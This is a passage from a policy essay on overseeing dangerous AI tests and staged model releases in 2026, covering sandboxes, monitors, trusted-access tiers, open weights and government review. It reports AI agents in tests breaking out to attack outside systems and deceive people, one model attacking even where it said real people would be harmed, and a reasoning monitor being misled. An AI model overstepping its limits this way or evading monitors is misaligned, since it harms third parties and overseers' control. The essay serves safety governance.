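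AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended the tests within about an hour. Faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, it had what it needed to solve the task properly but still broke the rules. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

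AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and monitors watch the agents as they work.

### What a review could have caught

| Check before the test | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the internet out of reach? | OpenAI had blocked it, but agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | No; checking the connection would have revealed the error | No; staff had allowed access on purpose |
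| Does every task have a permitted solution? | No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks | In at least two incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target | In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that there was none |
| Do the instructions set limits? | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway | They did not say which systems were off limits | They did not forbid deceiving people |
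| Is anyone watching live? | Monitors existed, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests | Generally not; Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards | Only general security monitoring |

A reviewer with this short list would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents and made AISI's much less likely. Live monitoring had a better chance of stopping OpenAI's, because no reviewer could have found the unknown flaws by reading a test plan. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company already knew what to look for.

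Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour. A monitor that also checks network traffic is less likely to be misled, because it can detect an outside connection regardless of how the model's reasoning describes it.

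Approval before a test is also not enough if nobody revisits it. OpenAI had warning signs for about six weeks before the attack, and it resumed testing in July before it understood what the message board meant. The 2026 biology policy is better on paper because it requires a team whose virus changes unexpectedly to stop and report it. An equivalent rule for AI would have ended OpenAI's approval as soon as staff found agents on the internet.

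### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model, with its safeguards off, can take over a company's network. The reviewer first asks what the test is for, because a dangerous test is worth running only if the result could change what the developer does. Biologists answer a similar question when they submit a risk-benefit assessment.

A safer test might answer the question almost as well. The developer could use simulated tools, as Anthropic did with its retrained model, much as a virologist might use a weakened strain. But a model may behave differently if it classifies the situation as simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about its own replays for this reason. A simulation may therefore be good enough to measure hacking skill but not to show whether a model would refrain from harming real people.

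If the developer needs a realistic network, the reviewer should look closely at how it is isolated. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the configuration before every test, and first have the model try to break out under close supervision. This break-out test is itself dangerous, so Anthropic recommends running it without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to limit an agent's permissions and not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) similarly argues that a test environment must prevent harm from the systems being tested "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

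The plan should also state what would stop the test, as the ferret team's mitigation plan did. For an agent, the trigger could be an outside connection, contact with another agent or an attempt to alter its own records. Because an agent can attack a system in minutes, whereas a scientist may have days to interpret a genetic sequence, software has to halt the run before a person has looked at it. Under Australia's guidance, operators should test their emergency shutdown in advance. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* also proposes stop conditions for automated biology laboratories, where an AI system's mistake could have physical effects.

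Publication is easier to plan before anyone has an exciting result, so the developer should decide in advance who may see the full transcripts, how it will warn the owners of any flawed software, and what it will leave out of the public report. A biological mitigation plan addresses similar questions. After its own incidents, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions but withheld the others to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. The reviewer should also distinguish hazardous information from commercial secrets. For example, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from its models' reasoning to protect intellectual property, not because the quotations were hazardous.

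### Scoring information hazards

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written for a biosecurity centre at RAND, offers a more formal way to make publication decisions. It covers *information hazards*, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. One example is al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which drew on published scientific articles but never led to a large-scale attack.

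Before a project begins, the lead researcher fills out a short form. If the project is unlikely to produce hazardous information, the researcher can skip the remaining questions, so most proposals pass quickly. For other projects, the researcher fills out a second form within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint, and repeats both forms at the end. The organisation's leaders check the answers and can bring in an independent review group.

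The assessment rates probability and impact on five-point scales, and each of the 25 combinations falls into a risk category. The paper's summary lists four categories: no risk, some risk, major risk and critical risk. Low-risk work can go ahead without restrictions. High-risk work may continue if the researchers leave sensitive methods or data out of their publications. In rare cases, the organisation may halt a project.

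Suppose testers find a jailbreak that makes a model give accurate advice on growing a dangerous virus. On the grid, publishing the jailbreak with the model's answers might score 4 for probability and 5 for impact. Publishing only the fact that a jailbreak worked, after the developer has fixed it, might score 1 for probability and still 5 for impact, because the possible disaster is just as bad but the report does much less to bring it about. The grid is useful because it leads testers to consider different versions of a report instead of just deciding whether to publish.

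The scores are judgements, and the researcher who wants to publish is the first to make them. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short. They tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects, which gives limited evidence of how other organisations would use them. AI developers would also need a faster schedule, since a red-team exercise can finish well within eight weeks. Because the grid covers only information, a test could get the lowest score and still escape onto the internet.

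### The case against review before testing

Delaying risky tests could make people less safe. While AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold for about two months, it could not use them to look for dangers in new models. A full committee could take even longer. The US biology panel may take 90 days to review a proposal, whereas OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra in 25 days. If review took three months, a company might release a model on time with less testing rather than wait.

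Most tests don't need this scrutiny. A model that answers multiple-choice questions without any tools cannot attack anyone. Australia's guidance concentrates on tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened its safeguards. A reviewer could use the same criteria and add any project that trains a model to be more dangerous or is likely to produce hazardous information. Everything else could go ahead after a few questions, as under the RAND framework.

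The objection about outside critics is harder to answer. A developer that controlled the review could reject an embarrassing test by calling it unsafe. Wasil and colleagues warned that badly designed limits on sharing could shut out people who would find flaws in a model. They also proposed that AI companies set up review boards drawn from their own safety and security teams. Such a board could sensibly check the company's own experiments, but it would have a conflict of interest if it also ruled on outsiders' experiments.

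Outsiders already depend on the companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model. METR disclosed that, while drafting its report on the Hugging Face attack, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. A lone researcher with a critical finding would probably feel this pressure more than an established organisation like METR.

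These objections apply more to a slow committee or a company veto than to review itself. A competent engineer outside the test team could have found most of the 2026 failures in a few hours. For tests run by outsiders, a company would find it harder to misuse an independent reviewer who had a short deadline and had to give written reasons. No public body has taken on that job. AISI would be an obvious candidate in Britain, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

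### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Independent testers often have to break a company's terms of use to show that its safeguards fail, and the company could then close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take either step against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

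Security researchers have partial protection in the US. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also may not cover AI research that has little to do with security, such as a study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

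A safe harbour from an AI company protects testers only from that company. When AISI's agents targeted a public software project, they broke the rules of GitHub, which hosted it. A promise from Anthropic not to sue would not have bound GitHub or the people the agents tried to deceive. Testers who give agents access to real networks would therefore need permission from the networks' owners, or a law that defines responsible testing. Such a law could reasonably require isolation, live monitoring and prompt reporting of accidents. Researchers who only type questions into a public chatbot should not have to meet those conditions.

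Protecting people who report accidents would also help. GovAI proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving both AI and biology, and Atanda and colleagues describe a proposal for non-punitive reporting in biological research. A similar registry for AI tests could have been useful in 2026. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents had happened in January.

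## Releasing a model in stages

After testing a model, a developer has to decide who may use it. The developer can widen access in steps as it learns more about the risks, and can withdraw access at every step except the last, when it publishes the weights.

### From internal use to open weights

| Stage | Safeguards that still work | What the developer can observe | Can it reverse the release? |
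|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All of them, including limits on which staff and agents may run the model | Every use, if its monitors cover them all | Yes |
| Selected partners | Contracts, lists of approved accounts and monitoring; filters may raise alerts without blocking anything | Prompts and answers, and usually what the partner is working on | Yes, by closing a few dozen or a few hundred accounts |
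| Vetted users | Identity checks, account security, monitoring and most filters | Prompts and answers, unless the customer has a privacy exemption | Yes, for one user or for all |
| General access through a service | Refusal training, the full set of filters and account bans | Prompts and answers, but little about who the user is | Yes, though it disrupts many customers |
| Open weights | Only what the developer trained into the model, which users can remove | Almost nothing | No |

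A developer can offer the same model at two stages of release at once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is publicly available and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it offers as a service. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, US export controls forced the company to take the model offline, and it later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval. If people had already downloaded the weights, no order could have withdrawn those copies.

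Even so, withdrawing a model doesn't recover what users already have. An attacker keeps any attack code the model wrote. A competitor may also have used *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve its model, Kimi K3.

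### How Anthropic released Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, staff had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

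Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) states that Amazon's cloud service offered the model only to organisations on an approved list, and that Amazon would contact them itself. An online summary of Anthropic's technical report, also called *Project Glasswing*, says that classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

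Anthropic planned to stage its safeguards as well, introducing new filters on a less dangerous Opus model and improving them there before relying on them for a model like Mythos.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

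One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had found that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had since found a way to limit what it was releasing, which helps answer doubts about the speed. When Fable's filters detect a request about a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, they pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, and that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for jailbreaks without finding a universal one, meaning a trick that works on almost any forbidden request.

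In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the filters kept sending those tasks to Opus. If the filters keep working, the public has a model that is much better in general but not much more useful for hacking. A narrower jailbreak could still expose some of the model's underlying ability. Biology is also a concern, because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

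In August, Anthropic added a stage between selected partners and direct access. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but could not give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model is riskiest when a malicious user can steer it, so a product that returns only a patch or an alert is much safer. The company also began working with security firms to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

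On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for direct access to Mythos-class models and moved its original partners into the highest of three tiers. General release still depended on the filters, so in November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.

### How trusted access works

The three tiers make up Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
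|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

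Suppose a small penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access. It gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number. If it lacks an industry accreditation or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It also supplies a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

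The firm must then attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins and devices it controls, limits outgoing network traffic, and runs background checks on staff. These rules are meant to stop a thief from taking over an approved account.

Approval covers work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to work for clients, and its staff must check the results before passing them on. Clients may not prompt the model or see its raw answers.

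Anthropic then relaxes the cyber filters that would block the approved work. It keeps its biology filters on, and at every tier it bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, the company retains users' data and has people review alerts from its automated systems. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how relaxing a filter changes a model's responses. A user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refuses by default, but for a user with trusted access it writes the code along with a vulnerable practice server. Even with trusted access, it refuses to try the attack on a live website and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves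 for more strictly vetted users, builds the attack and tests it on the practice server.

The request in OpenAI's example did not say who owned the website, so at the highest level the main protection is that OpenAI has checked the user and monitors the account. OpenAI trained the cyber version mainly to refuse less, not to improve its hacking ability.

Anthropic chose its first partners itself, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using automated identity checks where it could. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the plan as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. By October, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's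 approach by also accepting individual researchers who could show a government identity document.

An identity check establishes who someone is but not what they intend. If one in 1,000 approved users would misuse the model, Anthropic's first 200 or so partners would probably include none who would. But the company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and about 200 out of 200,000 would misuse them. Wider access therefore requires stronger filters or closer monitoring, even if the vetting is just as good.

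Monitoring is also limited when customers have *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the AI company does not store their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned that it might restrict its more permissive models for these customers, and for people who use the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they are doing. Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models keep it for internal work. It is developing a system to run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

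Applicants also vouch for themselves, as they do in biology. Anthropic can check a certificate against a public register, but it is much less likely to notice that a firm's background checks are careless.

### Tiers for open weights

When people run an open-weight model themselves, the developer has no account to close and no record of use to inspect. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can retrain such a model to stop refusing requests, sometimes within minutes. He describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer.

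Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking retraining made models less safe and standard tests often missed the change. Licences offer little protection because developers struggle to enforce them. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

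Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release weights only as widely as they can show to be safe. Their scheme amounts to four levels of access:

- Anyone may download a model that poses little risk under a credible standard. They expect this to cover most models.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials may download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive records in this way.
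- Other researchers may experiment with a restricted model in a sandbox, where they can use it without obtaining the weights.
- Some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology. Developers would also invest in making safeguards harder to remove, for example by encrypting parts of a model or using *unlearning*, which tries to erase a particular kind of knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues accept that these techniques are still immature.

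The sandbox seems safer than verified downloads because one leak turns a restricted download into an open release. If 1,000 laboratories held the weights and each had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 63%. With 50 laboratories, it would be about 5%. A sandbox keeps the weights in one place, but some research needs direct access to them.

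### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot instead tried to make the model itself less dangerous before publishing it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when AISI and its American counterpart tested it.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the model released to the public was still far better at hacking than K3.

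It may be hard to remove much more without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, not to special training in attacks.

Someone could also restore the removed material by retraining the published model. Retraining a model this large would take expertise and expensive computers, so the removal may still hinder less skilled attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much more common.

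The company also staged the release, but only briefly. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot first offered the model through its own apps and programming interface and promised the weights by 4 November. It published them that day, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders therefore had less than two weeks to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, much less time than the EU's code suggests for most evaluations.

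### How much time a staged release buys

Holding back a closed model protects people only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

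AISI's estimate for open models was four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. Results on individual tests are similar. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, describes a set of long tasks that every publicly evaluated model failed completely at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them early in 2026, and K3 solved some a few months later.

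With a lag of six to seven months, an open model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's would be expected in October or early November 2026. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models may not be equally good at hacking, and an average lag can't predict a particular release, but the dates suggest that the window before open models caught up was short.

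Anthropic's first partners had the model for nearly all of that time, but other defenders had much less. Business customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 from late August. Ordinary security teams could not apply for direct access until October, when an open equivalent may have been only weeks away. Each stage added for caution shortens the lead that the next group of defenders gets.

The time gained by restricting access is valuable only if defenders can use it. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing them. If software maintainers could repair 1,000 a month, fixing those alone would take ten months, which is longer than the lag. Money and staff for repairs may therefore do more good than another month of restricted access.

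A few months of restricted access would help less against biological weapons. A software patch protects the people who install it from a particular flaw, but nothing comparable makes a population immune to every virus a model might help someone build. For biology, developers therefore have more reason to keep the filters on permanently than to treat restricted access as a head start.

Restricting a model might also lengthen the lag. If competitors learn from a public model's answers, as Kratsios alleges, they can't learn from answers its filters withhold. Fable passes hacking requests to an older model, which could help explain why Kimi K3 was further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. But the allegation concerns one company, and open developers can also improve through their own research.

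### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another way to make open models safer is to control the data that could teach them something dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs) for information about viruses. The name refers to the laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers on the two scales do not correspond.

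The upper levels rely on a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system that holds the data. Researchers send their programs to it, and only results that pass a check may leave.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Most genetic sequences | None required |
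| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells | The structure of a viral protein | Managed access, with records of use, download limits and alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | How tightly a virus binds to human and animal tissue | Proof of identity, hardware security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
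| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families that infect people more transmissible, more virulent, or resistant to immunity or treatment | Transmission rates for different variants in animals | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment, with decoy data to expose intruders |
| BDL-4 | How variants from families that could cause human pandemics come to spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | The sequence of a variant that spreads better, with notes on what each part does | Screening of users in advance, facial recognition and a full record of where data came from, as well as the BDL-3 controls |

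An independent Pathogen Data Board would write precise rules for each level. The lead researcher would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would apply to both private and government-funded laboratories, and researchers could appeal. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

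The case for controlling data is strongest for specialised biology models, which work on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that such a model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request. They also cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

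Two models provide evidence that withholding training data has some effect. ESM3, a protein model, was trained without viral proteins, and Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses.

Filtering data gave incomplete protection. After researchers retrained Evo 2 on 110 harmful human viruses, it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Others got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins by giving it parts of them. Chan and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on filtering data alone.

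The Evo 2 experiment supports part of the BDL proposal and shows one of its limits. The researchers needed viral sequences to restore the missing ability, which confirms that data matters. But BDLs would apply only to newly created data, so anyone could still use sequences that are already public to retrain an open model.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a more basic uncertainty about their assumption that dangerous skills require detailed measurements of how viruses behave. Some existing models can predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will reproduce. If future models can learn the rest from ordinary sequences, the upper levels will protect data that attackers don't need.

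The definitions may also cause the same disputes as earlier biology policies. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise those policies for relying on what researchers could "reasonably anticipate", but each of their own restricted levels uses nearly the same phrase. They expect the board to replace this wording with objective rules, such as named virus families and amounts of data.

Secure computers powerful enough to train AI are expensive, and some of the proposed controls are not ready. For example, no one has found a reliable way to hide sensitive data throughout a research project. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, so the deadlines would need enforcement. Data also crosses borders as easily as weights do, so a laboratory in a country without the rules could publish what others had restricted.

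Controlling data has an advantage over controlling models because few groups can measure how thousands of mutations change a virus, while many people can retrain an open model. If the most dangerous measurements stayed restricted, developers could publish more biology models with less risk.

### Openness and irreversibility

Open weights let researchers study a model without its developer's permission. Without them, a company can decide what outsiders may see, as the disputes over embedded evaluators show. Open weights also help smaller businesses compete by letting them adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but they found few studies of how much open models contribute to the economy.

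Open models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending confidential code to an AI company. The irreversibility that makes a dangerous open model hard to stop also means that nobody can cut off the hospital's access, whereas customers who relied on Mythos 5 lost theirs when the US government intervened.

A developer can't correct a mistake in an open model once people have downloaded it. When someone finds a jailbreak for Fable, Anthropic can update the filters for every user at once, whereas Moonshot can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. AISI warns that open models' growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

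Safety reviews of open models can be useful even though users can remove the safeguards, because testers can examine the model without them and the developer can use the result to decide whether to publish at all. This is a better answer to people who call such reviews pointless than MacCarthy's reply that people can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too. MacCarthy also wants the US government to include open weights in its reviews, which apparently exclude them.

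MacCarthy also thinks governments could ban an open model that failed such a review, by ordering websites not to host it and cloud companies not to run it. A ban could reduce use of the largest models, because few people own computers that can run them, though determined attackers would still find copies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most users would have to rent servers. A ban would have less effect on small models and on servers in other countries, which is why MacCarthy wants the US and China to cooperate.

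The balance between benefit and risk depends on what is already public. An open model that is weaker than existing ones adds competition and little risk. The first open model to cross a dangerous threshold adds the most risk, so its developer has the strongest reason to release it first through a service or a sandbox.

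## Government review before release

Until 2026, American developers decided for themselves when a model was ready for the next stage of release. In June of that year the US government set up a voluntary review of advanced models, and ten days later it used export controls to force two of them off the market. Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to manage and disclose risks, but leave the decision to release a model with the company.

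### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the models that score highest.

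The agencies had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect government systems. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both jobs.

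The review covers models based only on their cyber ability, so it would exclude one that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
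- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The order puts the 30 days for government testing before release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. A developer that wanted partners to have a model on 1 October could let officials test it from 1 September. The public might not get the model until months later, because the order does not limit how long the partner stage can last.

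Thirty days is enough time for most hacking tests, and similar to the EU code's example of 20 business days.

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Another part mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of covered models. The order also required agencies to form a clearinghouse by 2 July to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The clearinghouse could make early access more useful, since Anthropic's first partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

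A final clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

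The ban covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

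Officials told Anthropic that they were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write that code, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

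If those results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders have only the company's account. But Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

An export control was also a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans. It protected Americans from other Americans only because Anthropic could not comply quickly without cutting off all users.

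Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the restrictions began.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The June order had described cooperation as voluntary, but for Anthropic it was now a condition of selling its best models.

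The dispute also exposed a missing threshold. Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun work on a scale with four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
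4. how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. It would probably also score low on the second, because Anthropic found that it unlocked only routine defensive tasks. A universal jailbreak circulating online would score high on several criteria. With such a scale, officials could at least have explained which part of the assessment they disputed.

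### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It had already been showing the model to officials for about a month. It expected some kind of staggered release, but not a limit of around 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement mentioned only telling the government which partners were taking part, not seeking its approval. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

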